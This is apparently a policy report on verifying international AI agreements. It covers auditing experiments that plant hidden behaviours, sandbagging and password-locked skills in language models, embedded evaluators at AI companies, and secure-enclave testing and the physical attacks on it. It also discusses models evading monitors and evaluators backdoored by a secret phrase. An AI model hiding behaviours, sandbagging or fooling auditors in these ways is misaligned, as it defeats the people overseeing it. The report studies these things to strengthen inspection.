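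Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had found the same pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which tested three kinds of secret: a forbidden word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. Black-box methods worked best in all three settings. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped consistently, but less.

The winning tools relied on control that ordinary users often lack, such as writing the opening words of the model's answer or having the model compose the user's side of the conversation. Inspectors would need more than a chat window to use them. An agreement would have to grant that control explicitly, but it could do so without releasing any weights.

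One problem with internal tools is that auditors don't know what to make of the results. In one set of Sheshadri and colleagues' models, an internal tool picked up features about programming-contest problems, a clear sign of the planted habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent still asked generic questions and missed it. Similarly, the British blue team's detector for deceptive internal activity correctly pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the team did not trust the detector enough to rely on it. Better auditors may get more out of white-box access than these experiments suggest, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards.

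Goyal and colleagues found a clearer benefit from access to a model's internal layers. They trained small detectors to tell lies from honest replies in four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and varied how much of the model each detector could use. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With 3,000 labelled conversations but no access to the internal layers, the detectors averaged 0.90. With only 100 conversations and access to one layer, they averaged 0.92. With both the larger set of conversations and the one layer, they reached 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing on average, so for this task inspectors could get most of the benefit from a single layer.

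The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Even with full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one type of lie two of the models did no better than guessing. A treaty body could not count on having examples in advance of the kind of lie it needed to detect.

Goyal and colleagues also tested a risk that arises when the host runs the machine during an inspection. They simulated a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different query. Inspectors who saw only the final yes-or-no answer could do no better than guess whether it was genuine. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers improved detection by roughly 0.2 on the same scale. The models in this experiment were tiny, with five input numbers each. A treaty body running its own copy would avoid substituted answers, and so would inspectors who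 ran the model on a computer that both sides had checked.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before an inspection there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has some forbidden behaviour, and that the inspectors never raise false alarms. If they find the behaviour 58 per cent of the time when it exists, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, then after a clean result the chance that the model has it anyway is

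(0.20 × 0.42) ÷ (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

On the hardest quarter of the AuditBench models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, if the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour is 20 per cent before an audit, a clean result lowers it only to about 16 per cent, which barely justifies doing the audit.

Real inspections could be harder or easier than the experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly to have one odd behaviour leaves traces that a behaviour acquired more gradually might not. Most of the models were also far smaller than current frontier systems. The people who planted the behaviours followed rules that a hostile state would ignore. For example, the British red team handed over its models' actual weights and was not allowed to train them to defeat detectors of internal activity. But Taylor and colleagues think that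 a model which has to reason its way to underperforming might be easier to detect than one trained directly to underperform.

Tests can also look artificial, which matters if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent the instructions, tool descriptions and code that surround a model in real use. Their measure of how well test conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, though the model's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Those materials are not in the weights, so a body that held only a checkpoint would have to invent them.

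Scher and Thiergart warned that the science of evaluation was so new that inspectors might be unable to assess many important properties, even if states solved the problems of security and of examining the right model. Later experiments mostly support that warning for concealed behaviour. They give more reason for optimism about assessing capabilities, as long as inspectors can retrain the model and know what a good answer looks like.

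### What a copy would add

No published experiment appears to have given one group of auditors a copy of the weights and another group equal access on the developer's premises. Goyal and colleagues compared levels of access only up to internal activity and left access to the weights for future research. The case for custody rather than access therefore has to rest on indirect evidence about what auditors could do differently with their own copy.

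The British game is the best evidence that time matters. With another week, the blue team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. A treaty body with its own copy of the weights could keep testing after a visit would have ended, but a treaty could also allow longer or repeat visits, since the 80-hour limit was a rule of the game. Custody has the advantage only if the host state would refuse such visits, or if inspectors had too many models to check to spend long on any of them.

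Better methods seem to matter more than repetition. On the AuditBench models that opposed AI regulation and were easiest to audit, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. If every run has that same chance of success, ten more runs would find the behaviour at least once with a probability of

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48 per cent.

With a tool that translates internal activity into plain language, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, so one run with this tool does better than ten with the old one. This result supports keeping models for later testing. It is probably the strongest experimental argument for custody, but it supports keeping a sealed checkpoint at the developer's site just as well, for as long as the host state lets inspectors in.

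Keeping a series of checkpoints could also help auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent identified the subject of a model's further training more accurately by comparing the model's internal activity before and after that training than by prompting it. The British blue team could not make such comparisons because the rules barred it from looking for the original models.

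None of the experiments tested whether letting the host watch the inspectors work makes a difference, but the British game suggests that it might. The red team was free to prepare its models for the questioning it expected, and questioning failed. Detectors of internal activity, which the red team could not train its models against, did somewhat better. A developer that sees the inspectors' tests on one visit could likewise prepare its next model for them. Custody keeps the tests private, but a secure enclave might do so without moving the weights, and inspectors could hold back some tests for later visits.

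A copy of the weights deposited before an incident would also let the treaty body examine the model afterwards without the developer's cooperation, if that model was the one involved. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a regulator called in after an incident can usually see only a model's inputs and outputs, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to examine anything more.

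Someone could test directly whether possession helps. Two groups of auditors would examine the same models with the same tools. One group would keep a copy, while the other would work on a host's machines under a visit's time limit, with the host watching. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, each group would need roughly

16 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 400 audits.

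Human teams can't do that, but AI agents can do it easily. Preparing enough different models would be harder, and it matters because repeated audits of the same model tend to fail in the same way.

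## Outside reviewers working inside AI companies

A few outside reviewers now work inside leading AI companies. Their terms show what developers will allow when no copy of the model weights leaves the building. Until the autumn of 2026, evaluation teams worked with these companies on a "limited, precarious and often remote basis", as Ough (2026) put it in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring such a team into the company's offices and let it publish its main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day.

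### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, and announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

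Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can still require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ["Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"]). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

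Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader right than the October announcement describes. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out details that could help other developers move faster.

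Access still changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

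A treaty body in METR's position could have stated its conclusion but not fully defended it, because the host had removed much of the evidence. Readers who already trust METR might accept such a conclusion, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would ask to see the evidence, and so would its allies.

The absence of a company veto does not reliably indicate how much a reviewer can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication entirely, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. They had seen only the company's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Reviewers had also disagreed publicly with Anthropic before the new arrangement. In May, METR (2026) said that the company's February report did not adequately support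 its conclusion about the risks from automated research.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ by organisation:

| Reviewer and company | What the reviewer can examine | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk teams | Redactions |
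| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints and training data | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
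| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce can ask for more access during the visit. OpenAI can say no, but Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

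Transluce warns that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports similar views from many safety researchers. Still, limited access can produce useful results. In October, METR reported that deep access to OpenAI had exposed gaps in how the company monitors its internal AI agents, which OpenAI then addressed.

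### Weights, retraining and copies

None of these agreements appears to let a reviewer take weights away. The reviewers work on the companies' premises, and Anthropic and OpenAI supply devices for the work. OpenAI offers its assessors access to "model checkpoints", which could mean the weights themselves, but for METR the agreement describes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which amounts to black-box access to a saved model. OpenAI had earlier used similar language when it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had been "provided" early checkpoints of its o3 model. The MIRI draft's duty to "provide" checkpoints could also mean only black-box access.

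Goodfire probably comes closest to white-box access, because its researchers will analyse what happens inside the models. Apollo will get tools and computing power for independent tests, and METR can run experiments to draw out hidden behaviour. Neither AI company appears to have announced a general right for reviewers to retrain its models, although in the auditing experiments retraining was the best way to recover hidden skills.

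Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained them itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outsiders reviewed the method and results but did not repeat the work, because it needed infrastructure and skills that few organisations outside the major labs have. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure.

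That is a fair reason for not repeating a very large experiment. It is less persuasive for the short retraining runs that worked in the auditing experiments. Suppose inspectors retrain the trillion-weight model from the earlier example for 16 steps, with 32 examples of 1,000 tokens in each step. The run needs about

16 × 32 × 1,000 × 6 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or a little over two chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. At $2 an hour, that is about $4 of computing. In practice, the inspectors would need to reserve many chips at once to hold the model, and would want to repeat the run dozens of times, but the cost would still be trivial for a developer. The harder part is letting outsiders write to a copy of the weights and then making sure that nobody keeps it.

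Reviewers have their own reasons to leave the weights with the developer. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it in March and probed its systems in May. In the May incident, the attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information and called both incidents near-misses. The second would have been much more alarming if METR had stored a developer's weights on those systems.

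### Government testing and legal powers

Governments have mostly relied on the same kind of voluntary access. The American and British AI institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In 2025, the American institute, by then called CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The institutes could find serious problems without holding the weights, but the companies were cooperating and wanted to know about the flaws.

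Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 92 of the EU's AI Act to compel access to a general-purpose model and examine it, if other information is insufficient or if it suspects serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API gives black-box access, and the article doesn't mention weights. The words "further appropriate technical means" might cover inspecting them, but it would be a stretch to read them as a right to keep a copy.

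Under the EU's AI Act, a company that refuses to give officials access to its model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the Act the best existing example of a legal duty to open a model to public officials. Its scope is much narrower than a treaty's would be, because it excludes military and national security uses and may not cover models that a company never places on the European market.

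The United States has chosen to rely on voluntary pledges from AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a White House accord on AI in September and have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its pledge by signing a contract with one on the last day.

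Audits also vary greatly in depth. AVERI, an American non-profit that promotes AI auditing, proposed four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At level 1, auditors have limited time and limited access to particular systems, much as outside testers already do. At higher levels, they get more non-public information and must take less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, and AVERI considers this the level that an international agreement would need.

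Auditors at level 4 could not rely on records the company had prepared for them. They would need standing access to its models, logs, computers and staff, plus independent ways of checking that all of these were genuine. Anthropic's arrangement with METR provides some of the standing access but seems to provide little of the independent checking, which matters most between rivals. The auditors would not need to own a copy of the weights for either the access or the checking, but they would need to be able to test the real weights at any time.

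### What developers and states have refused

The limits that developers have imposed on outside reviewers mostly concern time, scope and publication. Developers would plausibly refuse to give model weights to an AI treaty body, since models are expensive to train and a stolen copy would be valuable, but this is still a prediction because no such body exists.

In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access, months after the companies backed such testing at a summit. OpenAI and Anthropic later provided such access. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required written approval before outside testers published anything, and treated all outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI still prevents Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. Anthropic says it can't publish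 everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

States have their own reasons to refuse. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The next administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it, but a government that once treated weights as a controlled export could do so again. American export law can also count showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. A treaty would need an exemption for inspectors, or their visits could be illegal.

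Government classification would be harder to negotiate around. In 2024, the US nuclear weapons agency tested one of Anthropic's models in a top-secret computing environment because the test questions touched on nuclear secrets. No foreign inspector could have observed that test. A military model trained on classified documents would pose the same problem permanently, and a treaty might have to check such models using only the methods that reveal least.

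For commercial models, recent experience suggests that terms are negotiable. In late 2025, OpenAI's testers needed its approval to publish. A year later, OpenAI could only request redactions from Transluce, and Anthropic had given up its veto over METR. The chemical weapons inspectorate's rules on managed access show that states can also settle such limits in advance. A developer that won't release a transcript might let an inspector read it on a company screen, and one that considers its exact computing budget secret might confirm only that a training run stayed below the treaty's limit.

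The same experience also shows that these terms depend on circumstances. Ough suggests that Amodei's proposal could last because it might help companies avoid legislation. If the threat of legislation fades, they may offer less. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that the company can't revoke. The last objection is the most serious for a treaty, but it is also the one a treaty could best address, by making access a legal duty of the host state.

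### Which findings on-site review can support

On-site review probably works best for the second finding, that training stayed within a limit. The computing records, the engineers and often the chips are at the company, so inspectors can check each against the others. Redaction would also do less damage here than it did to METR's assessment, because a finding such as "This run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations" reveals little about how the developer trained the model. The inspectors would still have to defend that finding if the host disputed it, so the treaty would need to let them preserve the records, perhaps under seal on the premises.

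Working inside a company can also give inspectors reasonable confidence that they are examining the real model. A developer would struggle to pass off a weaker substitute to people who spend months among its staff and use the same tools, because a chance remark could expose the deception. A formal finding would still need a hash of the deployed weights, which the public terms at Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to provide for.

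For detecting forbidden capabilities, on-site review can be as good as custody if inspectors are allowed to retrain the model and have enough time. Concealed behaviour is harder to assess. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is premature to talk of auditing such risks. Even an inspector with perfect access would have to rely on judgement, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

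Outside reviewers can only partly check for undeclared models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the reviewers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This access is valuable because customers never see these models. But the reviewers largely relied on each company to say which model was the most capable, and visiting a declared office cannot rule out a secret project elsewhere. When weights are to be destroyed, inspection has an advantage over custody because the inspectors hold no extra copy.

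The host's control over what inspectors see affects all of these findings. Suppose a training run produces a million transcripts, and in 500 of them the model tries to evade its monitors. That is one in 2,000. If inspectors choose 6,000 transcripts at random, the chance that they miss every bad one is

(1 − 1/2,000)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

If the host chooses the 6,000, it can leave out all 500, and inspectors would learn almost nothing from a clean result. So inspectors need to draw the sample themselves from the complete set, and they need a way to know that the set is complete. A developer could commit to a hash of each transcript as the run produces it, which would at least make later deletions visible.

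Transluce's right to publish the requests that OpenAI turned down is a useful protection and easy to provide. It can't prevent a refusal, but it lets readers know which questions the reviewers couldn't answer. Apollo has negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work. A treaty could go further and let the treaty body draw a negative conclusion when a host refuses access without a good reason.

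Inspectors would also learn far more from months of conversation with engineers than from a short tour. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules can delay a reviewer's move to a competitor, but the reviewer will still remember what they learned.

Finally, the host can end the visit. Under a voluntary agreement, a company that did this would suffer some bad publicity. Under a treaty, expelling inspectors would be a violation that other states could respond to, although they would not know what the inspectors would have found.

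### When the inspectors come from a rival state

METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows reviewers a great deal and then controls what they publish. This makes sense when the company trusts the reviewers more than it trusts the public. It fails when inspectors report to a rival government, because the host most wants to keep the evidence from that government, and the inspectors will have read the documents before anyone redacts the report.

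The host would therefore have to filter the information before anyone saw it. It would probably rule out open conversations with engineers and free use of internal tools first, even though these make deception hardest to sustain. Inspectors could still run agreed tests, watch a computer hash the weights, or supervise the short retraining of a temporary copy on a jointly checked machine. These activities answer specific questions and reveal relatively little else.

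The choice of inspectors would itself be disputed. Transluce can send only employees whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Arms-control agreements usually let states object to individual inspectors too, and a state could make inspection useless without formally refusing it by rejecting every skilled candidate. The closeness that Gyges criticises in METR is also part of the reason Anthropic lets METR's staff in. A Chinese inspector would be more independent of an American developer but much less welcome, as would an American inspector at a developer in Hangzhou. Both sides might find staff from third countries more acceptable, but the UNSCOM case shows that working for an international body doesn't rule out espionage.

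The United States and China would not gain equally from mutual visits. Many of the best Chinese models have published weights, so foreigners can already study them without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that were done without the companies' involvement, and CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights in 2025 to test them on its own servers. China has no such access to the closed models of Anthropic or OpenAI. American negotiators might conclude that they had more to lose from allowing visits, unless they most wanted to see unpublished Chinese models.

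Reciprocity could nonetheless make access more durable than a company's promise, because a government that expelled the other's inspectors would expect to lose its own inspectors abroad. Each government would need only 30 inspectors to cover five developers in the other country, assuming six people per developer, as at Anthropic. The United States once kept about that many inspectors outside a single Soviet missile factory.

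## Tests run remotely in secure enclaves

Rival governments could avoid much of the trouble over inspectors by sending test questions instead. A secure enclave would run the model on them while hiding the weights from the treaty body and the questions from the developer.

Outside testers have rarely been able to keep their questions secret from the developer. When they test a closed model through the developer's normal service, the developer can read every question. They could keep the questions secret by running the model themselves, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights for that purpose. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the tester's secrets.

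### How a sealed test works

The protection starts in the chip factory. The maker burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private key from them for signing messages. The maker also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Using the method that Trask and colleagues describe, a treaty body's test would go roughly like this:

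1. One side starts an enclave. The chip creates a fresh key, encrypts everything in the enclave's working memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. As the software loads, each layer calculates a hash of the next one before handing over control. Together, these hashes form a measurement, which identifies exactly what software the enclave loaded.
3. The chip signs the measurement along with a random number from whoever requested it, which proves that the report is new. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so that each side can send it messages that only this enclave can read.
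4. The developer and the treaty body each check the signature and compare the measurement with the one they expect.
5. If it matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the treaty body sends the encrypted questions. Both approve the program that will use them.
6. The program puts the questions to the model, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The comparison in step 4 means little unless both sides know which software the expected hash identifies. They can find out by building the software from its published source code and hashing the result, as long as the build always produces an identical file. A single honest expert who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

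The program in step 5 may contain secrets. The developer's code reveals how its model works, and the treaty body's code may reveal what the body is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, and software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

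The result could still leak information, because a rigged scoring program could hide pieces of the weights in the last digits of a score. Both sides should therefore fix the form and length of the result in advance. Fifty yes-or-no answers carry at most 50 bits, while the trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 8 × 10¹² bits.

### Whom each side has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip maker, which certifies the keys and writes low-level firmware that outsiders can't rebuild. Trask and colleagues argue that the maker and the company running the machine would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. That is fairly reassuring for a hospital that rents a cloud server, but less so for the Chinese government, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and Washington could pressure the chip maker and an American cloud company at the same time. Baker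 and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on chips for verification. They propose open designs for the security features, and ways to scan a finished chip to check it against its published design.

Both sides also have to trust whoever houses the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, explains that the design protects against the operator's software but assumes that the physical host won't attack the chips. In a commercial cloud, the operator and the physical host are usually the same company, so customers who don't trust its software must still trust it not to attack the chips.

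Finally, they have to trust the people who wrote and reviewed the approved code. Attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. If a programmer left a security flaw in it, by accident or on purpose, the chip would still sign the measurement.

### Pilots from 2024 to 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial in 2024, in which OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. No real secrets were at risk because GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Moving the files, computing and returning the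 results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests on a larger model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave could use only ordinary processors, so they compressed each weight to four bits to save memory. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from the ordinary processors, which produced only 2.04 tokens a second even without the enclave.

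The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compression and to a lower limit on how much text the model could process. A treaty body that had to shrink a model to fit it into an enclave could therefore underestimate what the full model can do.

Google DeepMind and its partners first used real secrets in pilots announced in August 2026. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on one H100 GPU. AVERI, the auditing non-profit, brought unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. These prompts covered hazards including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for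 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

The paper on the pilots gives no scores for the model, so the pilots' main result is that the procedure worked, though with gaps. Google could not easily rewrite all of the model's code with publicly available functions, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody could inspect or check against the agreed list. AVERI also could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its measurement, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

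Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the evidence. AVERI could reasonably accept that in a friendly pilot. But if a treaty body accused a state on such evidence, it would have to rely on a developer from the accused state to show that the test was genuine.

Developers have their own reasons to take part, since a score is more convincing if the model could not have seen the questions beforehand. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has seen them to a student who has peeked at an exam, and expect the method to be especially useful for sensitive tests in cybersecurity and by governments. In medicine, the method is already past the pilot stage. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports on a service that tests medical AI on patient records without exposing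 the records or the model's code.

### Running large models across many chips

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's enclave mode worked on only one H100 at a time, but that limit has since gone. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with 229 billion and 397 billion weights inside an enclave that covered up to eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in one server. With well-configured software, the 229-billion-weight model ran about 1 to 3 per cent slower than without the enclave. With standard software, the slowdown could reach 30 to 40 per cent.

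Other measurements are less flattering. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, lost between 35 and 63 per cent of normal output when they ran an 8-billion-weight model in enclave mode on a single H200 chip. Software that nobody had adapted to enclaves may explain much of this. Even at the worst figure, a test that normally takes one day would take

1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days,

which a treaty body with no customers waiting could easily accept.

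Memory is a harder limit. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight of them has

8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes, or about 1.5 terabytes.

The trillion-weight model fits on one server if each weight takes up one byte, with some room left for the calculation. At two bytes per weight, it needs more than one server. Asad and Grunseid explain that enclave mode blocks the fast direct route between chips in different servers, so data must take an indirect route. They did not measure how much time this adds, and Trask and colleagues leave clusters of many servers to future work.

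Newer hardware should make this easier. VentureBeat describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack as the first to extend an enclave across a whole rack, with encryption on every link between its 72 AI chips. In July 2026, Nvidia said it was moving the system into full production. A treaty body could therefore probably run a frontier-sized model in an enclave now, though no one appears to have published a test of a leading closed model at that scale. The B200 measurements also rest on the assumption that the enclave is secure. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal details of a model, a risk that doesn't arise with a single chip.

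Enclaves can also host retraining, which was the most reliable way to recover hidden skills in the auditing experiments. Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 40 billion weights on eight chips, and in most runs the enclave slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent. Retraining every weight of a trillion-weight model would need more memory than one B200 server has. Inspectors could instead freeze the original weights and train only a small added set, which needs far less memory.

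### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat the leading enclaves. One team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, broke the latest versions from Intel and AMD using cheap, widely available electronics, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek reported that the same work broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the Intel or AMD enclave beside them.

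The makers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks, and neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel (2025) said the new research did not change this position. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real fix would require changes to the processor itself, but closely guarded data centers are much safer because an attacker needs physical access to the machine.

That answer is sensible for a cloud customer, whose provider employs guards and has a reputation to protect. Under a treaty, the guards might work for the government under inspection. That government could also buy identical machines and practise attacking them for months. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that AI chips had not undergone enough real-world testing to justify confidence in their security against a state. MIRI's *Summary* of their work repeated the warning in 2026, after the attacks.

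What an attacker gains depends on who has the machine. The developer's own government would want to read the test questions or, worse, forge a signed report of a test that never took place. It probably has little need to steal the weights, but anyone else with the machine could take them. A treaty body can write new questions, but it can't recall stolen weights, and it might rely on a forged result for years.

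Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on different makers' hardware, which makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each of three enclaves, independently of the others. To forge all three results, the attacker has to break every one, a chance of

0.1³ = 0.1 per cent.

To steal the weights, breaking any one of them is enough, and that chance is

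1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent.

A treaty body that worried mainly about forged results might accept this trade, but a developer that worried about theft would not.

More public attempts to break this equipment would help. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a start-up called Lucid Computing runs a testbed for verification tools on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the tools, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

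### Fixed tests and open-ended investigation

An enclave works best when both sides know beforehand exactly what will run, but auditors often can't plan every test in advance. An auditor might get an odd answer, follow it up, look at the model's internal activity and perhaps retrain the model to see what changes. Under a strict approval rule, each of these steps needs new code and new consent.

The 2024 pilot gives a rough idea of the cost. About 27 of its 28 minutes went on setting up and agreeing on the test, so a hundred rounds at that pace would take

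100 × 27 minutes = 45 hours.

The two organisations were friendly and were testing a public model. Rival governments might take days over each round, if they agreed at all.

The developer and the treaty body could instead approve a set of operations in advance. For example, the body might be allowed to ask any question, read any layer and retrain the model for up to 16 steps without further permission. Restricting its hidden code to an agreed list of functions would let it change its tests without showing them to the developer. However, the more freely the body can examine the model, the more strictly the developer will want to limit the results that leave the enclave, because detailed internal readings could help someone rebuild the weights. Investigators would then have to choose their next step after seeing very little of what the last one found.

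Scher and Thiergart suggest that two governments could jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to investigate a model using direct access to its weights. If the bot ran inside an enclave, it could follow up odd answers and retrain the model as a human auditor would, then report only its conclusion. The AuditBench experiments make the idea look more practical than it did in 2024, although the auditing agent they tested often missed the planted behaviour even with the best tools.

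Trust may be a bigger obstacle than skill. Each government would worry that the other had trained the evaluator to pass any model that used a secret phrase, like the passwords in the auditing experiments. Joint control of the training data would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. The model under test might also try to manipulate the evaluator through its answers, which the evaluator would have to read.

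A government accused of a violation will want to know what the evaluator found, but a detailed answer could reveal secrets about the model. A sensible compromise would be to treat the evaluator's verdict as grounds for an on-site inspection rather than as proof. Both governments could first test the evaluator on models with planted faults to learn how often it misses them or raises false alarms.

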